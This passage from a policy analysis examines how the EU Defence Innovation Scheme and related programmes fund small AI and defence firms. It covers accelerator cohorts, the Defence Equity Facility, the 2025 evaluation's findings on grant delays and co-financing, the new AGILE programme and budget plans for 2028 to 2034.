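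A wider count also includes products that could hardly work without software that interprets sensor data or steers a vehicle. This adds Fernride, which works on autonomous ground vehicles for logistics, and Fiducial, which gives drones on-board awareness of their surroundings, bringing the total to five, or 25%. More information might show that several others qualify, including a maker of drone interceptors and a maker of unmanned vessels, but a person could also steer those products by remote control.

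- **Ascent Lumina**, from Latvia, makes artificial colour and thermal images for training AI models that recognise objects. A model needs many labelled examples of a tank under camouflage at night, and few companies have access to real ones. The risk is that a model learns quirks of the artificial images and then does worse on real footage, so a buyer would want to test it on real data.
- **SE3 Labs**, from Germany, sells AI for battlefield intelligence. The company applied for its EDF grant for COP-GPT before it entered the accelerator, so the grant is not a result of the programme.
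- **X Reality Factory**, from Spain, develops AI that supports decisions in combat and in the use of autonomous systems.

AI firms are harder to count in the later cohorts. Six of the 20 companies in the second cohort work on defence against drones, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026). One is Dronetag, a Czech company that makes systems to detect and identify drones. Such systems may use AI to recognise a drone in a camera image, but they can also detect its radio signal with more conventional methods. For the third cohort, Starburst lists the companies without their products. One is called Swiftstrike AI, but a name is not reliable evidence, since a company can use AI without advertising it or add "AI" to its name to attract investors.

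If the first cohort is typical, each of the three cohorts has included three to five AI companies, or 9 to 15 in total. Some, like SE3 Labs, were already working on defence when they joined, so the accelerator has probably introduced no more than a dozen or so AI companies to the defence market, though the help may matter a good deal to them.

Starburst's announcements of the cohorts do not report any contracts or investments resulting from the programme. The first cohort should have finished in early 2026 and the second in late November, so it is early to expect many sales to ministries, which buy slowly. Investment could come sooner. The Commission could use the companies that narrowly missed selection as a comparison group. If the 20 winners raised much more money over two years than the next 20 on the list, that would be fairly good evidence that the accelerator works. Without such a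 comparison, it is hard to tell whether a successful graduate benefited from the programme or was simply a strong company to begin with.

### The Defence Equity Facility

A company that wants to build a factory or hire a sales team needs investors, because a €120,000 voucher is far too small. In the survey of defence SMEs from 2021 and 2022, most had held back from looking for any. EUDIS addresses this problem through the Defence Equity Facility, which has €175 million for 2024 to 2027, with €100 million from the EDF and the rest from the European Investment Fund (EIF).

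The EIF manages the facility's money and invests it in private funds, which can be venture capital, private equity or private debt funds. It invests as a limited partner, meaning that it supplies money but the fund's managers choose the companies, so a start-up cannot apply to the facility. According to the European Commission, the EIF contributes 25% of a fund's total size on average, with no minimum or maximum amount.

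Suppose that the EIF puts €20 million into a new €80 million private fund, and the managers invest €4 million in a start-up with software for guiding drones. Of that investment, €1 million can be traced back to the facility, but the start-up deals only with the fund, which will want shares and probably a seat on the board. If the fund is under European control, the investment avoids the foreign-ownership problem that can keep a company out of EDF projects.

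If the full €175 million made up an average of 25% of each fund, it would support funds worth €700 million. This is more than the €500 million the Commission hoped for in 2022 and about a third of the estimated €2 billion in equity that defence firms lacked. However, some of the other investors would probably have put money into defence without the EIF, especially after the war made the sector more attractive in 2022. The funds can also back dual-use companies, whose main customers may be civilian.

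The Commission's January 2026 presentation to governments gives the size of the facility, but not how much of it the EIF had committed, how many companies had received money from the funds, or what share of those companies work on AI. The €700 million is therefore what the facility could support, and the amount that has reached companies may be far lower. Money the EIF has committed can take years to reach them, since a venture fund typically invests over about five years.

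Private managers are free to choose their investments and lose money on bad ones, so they have good reason to examine the technology and the market closely. They can also decide faster than a committee of governments. But they look for companies that can grow quickly and sell to many customers. A small firm with an excellent tool for one navy may be useful to Europe's defence and still be a poor investment. A grant or a direct order from the navy would suit that firm better.

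### Matchmaking and business coaching

The matchmaking service helps companies find investors, partners and customers. SMEs, somewhat larger firms, corporations, investors and military users can join its online platform at any time, and Ukrainian organisations can also take part. Each company gets its own matchmaking plan and can attend events and training. The Commission planned more than ten events for 2026, some of them online, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission approves €1 billion EDF work programme*. The value of the service depends on how many meetings lead to an investment or an order, and the number of events is a poor guide to that.

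Business coaching is for SMEs already in an EDF project. In its first year in the project, an SME can ask for up to 15 days with an expert, spread over six months, to work on business issues such as growth strategy. A small AI firm brought into a consortium for its technical skills could use the time to work out who will buy the product when the grant ends.

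## 2025 and 2026: what evaluations found and what the EU changed

In June 2025 the Commission published its interim evaluation of the EDF, which also covers EUDIS. The directorate-general that runs the fund also led the evaluation. During 2024 it consulted about 330 companies, governments and other organisations, and received their views in some 100 questionnaire replies, 35 position papers and 20 meetings and workshops. It combined these with its own programme data. A group led by the consulting firm PwC helped with the workshops and wrote supporting studies.

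The first EDF projects started in early 2023 and none had finished, which limited what anyone could find out. The EDF Regulation lists indicators to track but gives no starting values or targets, so there is no agreed number for checking the European Commission's conclusion that the fund has "effectively achieved its short-term success indicators". The Commission also asked grant holders about patents and got no answers.

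Many of the favourable findings come from organisations that receive the money. For example, the Commission writes that 80% of the beneficiaries it consulted rated EDF funding as "important to essential". In its chart of answers from large companies, 38% called the funding moderately important for their research and development, and 44% called it essential or very essential.

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of evaluations, gave a positive opinion "with reservations". It wanted more evidence from companies that had stayed out of the fund. It also objected to using an economic model to demonstrate benefits, because the model makes forecasts and cannot show what has already happened. The Commission then relied less on the model but kept the headline forecast of 32,413 extra jobs in 2030. The evaluation is more useful on who takes part and how long the process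 takes, because the Commission has records of both.

### Small firms and newcomers

SMEs made up 43% of the 1,366 organisations in projects from the 2021 to 2023 calls and received about 20% of the money. The average SME therefore got about a third as much as the average non-SME participant. Some gap is to be expected, since a software company with 20 employees cannot spend as much as a shipyard.

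Most SME participations (73%) were in thematic projects, where the Commission sets the subject and companies of any size can apply. The money was split similarly. If a quarter of SMEs' 20% share of the fund came through non-thematic calls, small firms received about 5% of the fund through them, or roughly €155 million over three years. An AI start-up is therefore more likely to enter the EDF as a specialist in a larger project, for example by supplying image recognition for an armoured vehicle, than through a call designed for small firms.

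The Commission counted 504 first-time participants in 2021, 275 in 2022 and 286 in 2023. These are organisations that had not taken part in an EU defence research programme before. They can include companies that have supplied their own defence ministries for decades, so the count does not show how many participants came from civilian industry. The two earlier programmes were also small, so most participants in 2021 were bound to be new.

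For the 2025 calls, the European Commission reports that SMEs were 38% of "all entities selected" and will receive 21% of the funding. The fall from the evaluation's 43% may not be real, because the evaluation counted each organisation once over three years and the Commission does not explain how it counted in 2025. The 57 projects have 18 participants on average, which makes about 1,000 places, filled by only 634 different organisations. If the Commission counted places, large companies that join many projects would lower the SME share. The SME share of funding is easier to compare and has barely changed.

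According to the evaluation, 131 SMEs had also received EUDIS business coaching by March 2025, and 94% of those who answered a questionnaire rated it very good or excellent. These ratings measure satisfaction and are weak evidence of whether the companies sold more. The Defence Equity Facility had signed two deals about a year and a half after its launch, with 16 more under examination. The Commission expected it to invest up to 60% of its €175 million by the end of 2025 and to commit the rest by the end of 2026.

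### Nearly 21 months to a signed grant

The Commission publishes average times for the whole fund:

| Call year | Time to apply | Deadline to result | Result to signed grant | Deadline to signed grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 months, 1 week | 223 days | 147 days | 370 days |
| 2022 | 6 months | 211 days | 175 days | 386 days |
| 2023 | 7 months, 3.5 weeks | 176 days | 213 days | 389 days |

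A company that started work on its application when the Commission published the 2023 topics, in late March, would on average have waited nearly 21 months for a signed grant, until mid-December 2024. Applicants had asked for more time to apply because they need to find partners abroad and get governments to sign declarations, but smaller organisations told the Commission that they wanted a faster route for smaller projects.

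The Commission now evaluates proposals faster, but winners do not get their money any sooner. Between 2021 and 2023 it cut 47 days from the evaluation, while the time from result to signature grew by 66 days. One likely reason is that it moved some checks, such as those on foreign control and SME status, to after the result, which spares losing applicants some paperwork. Governments and companies also have to agree on security rules and co-financing before signature, so a small research grant with no secret material and no co-financing may be signed faster than average.

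In the war in Ukraine, developers of software and unmanned systems improve their products in cycles of weeks or months, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies' *From spending to strength* (2026). A start-up that planned a project in spring 2023 around the best image-recognition model it could find would have begun the funded work around the start of 2025, when better models were probably available and the enemy had changed its camouflage. The start-up could reduce the problem by promising to solve a task, such as finding vehicles under trees, and choosing the model later, but it would still have to pay its engineers from other money until the funded work began.

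Delays can continue after signature because companies often need a government licence to send defence-related information to a partner in another EU country. Missing licences caused delays of 10 to 18 months in some projects. This could be a serious problem for an AI project whose partners need to share military images for training.

### Missing money and missing customers

The 2021 to 2023 projects needed about €760 million in co-financing, or 19.6% of eligible costs. The share rose from 12% in 2021 to 29% in 2023 as more projects began to build prototypes.

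Companies told the Commission that no EU-funded defence project had all its co-financing in place when the grant was signed, and that some still lacked it years later. Governments usually need an agreement with each other first, which takes more than two years, often because of disputes over intellectual property. EUDIS research grants and technological challenges avoid the problem because they need no co-financing. The SME development projects chosen in 2024 had a fairly small co-financing gap of 13%. But a small AI firm in a large prototype project depends on several ministries agreeing, and has less cash than its partners to cover the wait.

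A successful project also has no guaranteed customer. Defence ministries sign letters of intent for development projects, but these do not oblige them to buy anything. Half of the governments that answered a questionnaire said they were already buying results from the EDF or its predecessors, or were likely to do so soon. The other half said it was too early to tell.

The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), a short report published with the evaluation, cites AI4DEF, whose surveillance and threat-recognition tools Ukrainian forces use, as an example of success. AI4DEF is the best-known AI result in this group, but it began under the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which held its last calls in 2020, two years before EUDIS existed. It is good evidence that EU grants can lead to AI tools that soldiers use, though it does not show whether EUDIS has done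 so.

### Are many small grants worth the cost?

The Commission found that many small projects are less cost-effective to manage than a few large ones, and said that the annual SME and disruptive technology calls produce many small projects. In 2023 the average project officer handled seven projects worth €51 million in total. Seven grants of €4 million would total €28 million, so if each project takes the same amount of work, the staff cost per euro would nearly double.

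Applicants bear costs too. If each of the 279 proposals for the 2026 SME research call cost just €50,000 to prepare, the applicants together spent about €14 million competing for €35 million. Companies have suggested a two-stage process in which only those with a promising short proposal write a full one. The Commission worries that this would attract even more proposals and overload its evaluators. But because so few proposals can win, a short first stage would probably save applicants far more work than it would create for the Commission.

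Large defence companies told the Commission that the EDF funds so many projects that too little money is left for major weapons systems. *EDF 2.0* (Taylor, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports a similar criticism, that the EDF spreads its money like a sprinkler when it should concentrate it like a fire hose. Small firms instead want more small projects and quicker decisions. The Commission has so far moved in their direction, roughly doubling the EUDIS share of the EDF since 2022.

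### Complaints about speed and foreign ownership

Members of the European Parliament have called for faster and more flexible EDF funding, especially for disruptive technologies. The EU's auditors raised similar concerns in April 2023. According to Research Professional News' *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays*, they criticised delays in earlier defence research and the lack of plans for using the results. They also asked the Commission to shorten the time between the application deadline and the signed grant. The averages above show little sign of progress up to the 2023 calls.

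The Commission responded in June 2025 with a proposal to simplify the EDF. According to Clapp's briefing for the Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, the proposal would make the award criteria more flexible and keep ownership checks valid for longer. A start-up with unchanged owners could then apply again with less paperwork. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can give a grant to an existing consortium without a new competition. Skipping the competition would save time but could make it harder for new AI firms to get EDF funding.

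Critics also object to the rules on foreign control. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis cited by Taylor, and co-written by a former representative of the British arms company BAE Systems, the rules make it harder to work with foreign-owned companies on advanced technology. Many research organisations like the rules because they keep projects free of American export controls. The rules are also less of a barrier than they may seem, as 24% of the 2021 to 2023 projects include at least one organisation based in or controlled from a non-associated country. Taylor expects no change apart from the exception already made for Ukraine.

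### Learning from Ukraine

Small firms and research organisations told the Commission that the EU was "missing an opportunity" to learn from Ukraine's industry and armed forces. Ukrainian engineers work with frontline units and can change a design in weeks. An EDF project lasts around three years, and its partners may have little contact with the soldiers meant to use the result.

The EU had already opened a Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv in September 2024. Its staff come from the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service and work in the EU's delegation. According to the EU Defence Innovation Scheme's *EU Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv (EUDIO)*, they discuss military needs with the Ukrainian authorities, look for obstacles to cooperation and bring companies together. The office could help an AI firm find a Ukrainian partner with battlefield data.

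BraveTech EU, which the Commission and Ukraine announced in 2025, is meant to connect Ukrainian innovation with EU programmes through joint development and rapid testing. Under the plan, the EU would provide up to €50 million, drawing on the EDF and EUDIS, to match €50 million from Ukraine. The approach suits AI well, because a model for recognising vehicles needs recent images and regular corrections from its users. What worked in Ukraine may be hard to copy elsewhere, however. Taylor notes that a country at war cannot wait for long testing and certification, while EU countries still require both.

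### European Innovation Council money for defence

Access to finance is still a significant constraint for defence SMEs, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). The review is based mainly on public information and interviews and is not a full audit. In June 2026 the Commission opened a new source of funding by allowing the European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's funder of young technology companies, to support defence and dual-use work.

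Start-ups and SMEs that develop dual-use technology, including AI, can now apply for EIC grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million. Defence companies that want to expand production can apply for up to €30 million each in equity under a new €100 million call. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026), no EU programme had invested directly in the shares of defence companies before. The Defence Equity Facility, by contrast, invests through private funds.

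The change partly removes the civilian-only restriction that the Commission had identified as an obstacle in 2022. A company with image-recognition software for farms could now seek EIC money for a version that also finds mines. The defence call will help very few firms, since €100 million covers only three investments of the maximum size. The EIC also plans to join funding rounds typically worth €50 million to €150 million or more, far more than most EUDIS companies could raise.

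### AGILE: grants in four months

The EU's most direct response to complaints about speed is AGILE, the programme for agile and rapid defence innovation, which is separate from EUDIS and has a budget of €115 million. The Parliament approved it on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). National governments adopted it six days later, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026).

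| | EUDIS grants for SMEs | AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €65 million in 2026 | €115 million in total |
| Subject | Applicants choose | Governments help set the challenges |
| Time to grant | About 13 months after the deadline (EDF average, 2023) | 4 months (target) |
| Aim | Research, or development towards a tested product | Use by armed forces within 1 to 3 years |
| Calls | Every year | First call expected in early 2027 |

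The targets come from Şeker's (2026) report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek*. AGILE is also supposed to give small firms faster access to test sites, connect them with large defence companies and make their products easier to buy. Ukrainian participants are eligible, according to The News International's *EU clears €115M AGILE initiative to boost small-scale defense tech and startups* (2026).

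For an AI firm with a working prototype, AGILE looks like a better fit than an EDF development grant. If the Commission meets its target, a company that applies in spring 2027 could have the money by late summer, while its software is still up to date. Because governments help choose the challenges, a successful applicant should have at least one ministry interested in the result. But AGILE won't fund a good idea that falls outside those challenges, so the open EUDIS calls would suit a company with such an idea better.

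Four months is an ambitious target. The Commission took 176 days just to evaluate the 2023 EDF proposals, and if AGILE is as popular as the SME calls, its evaluators will have hundreds of applications to read. Simpler purchasing rules would help only if ministries have money for the product and want to buy it.

AGILE also adds to the number of programmes. The European Court of Auditors warned in its 2026 review that poor coordination between EU funding streams, and between EU and national funding, could cause duplication and let gaps persist. An AI start-up now has to choose between EUDIS, the EIC, AGILE and its own government's programmes, all with different rules. A firm with ten employees may miss the one that suits it best, while a larger company can pay someone to study them.

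### Plans for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to replace the EDF Regulation from 2028 with a much larger European Competitiveness Fund, which would combine 14 existing programmes. One of the fund's four parts, with a proposed budget of €130.7 billion, would cover resilience, security, the defence industry and space. The proposal includes a specific programme for defence research and innovation, and the fund is meant to support start-ups and SMEs, among others.

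It is unclear how much of the €130.7 billion would go to the kind of support EUDIS provides, because the proposal does not divide the money between defence, space and the other areas. In *Opinion 01/2026* (2026), the European Court of Auditors asks for at least an indicative breakdown. It also points out that the proposal does not require an evaluation of the fund after it ends. This would repeat a weakness of the EDF, which started without baselines or targets.

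The auditors expect the new fund to make more use of pre-commercial procurement, in which public authorities pay companies to develop a product before it is on the market. This could help small AI firms, because a ministry that pays for development has a clearer interest in the result than one that signs a letter of intent. Taylor is more worried that the fund's structure could separate research and disruptive innovation from development and production, and recommends a protected budget for defence research.

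Governments and the Parliament still have to agree on the budget. By early December 2026, negotiations seemed likely to produce about €92 billion for resilience, security, defence and space, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies. That is 30% less than the Commission proposed. The EDF started with 38% less than the Commission's first proposal, so a large cut would not be unusual. Even €92 billion would leave room for a bigger successor to EUDIS, if negotiators want one.
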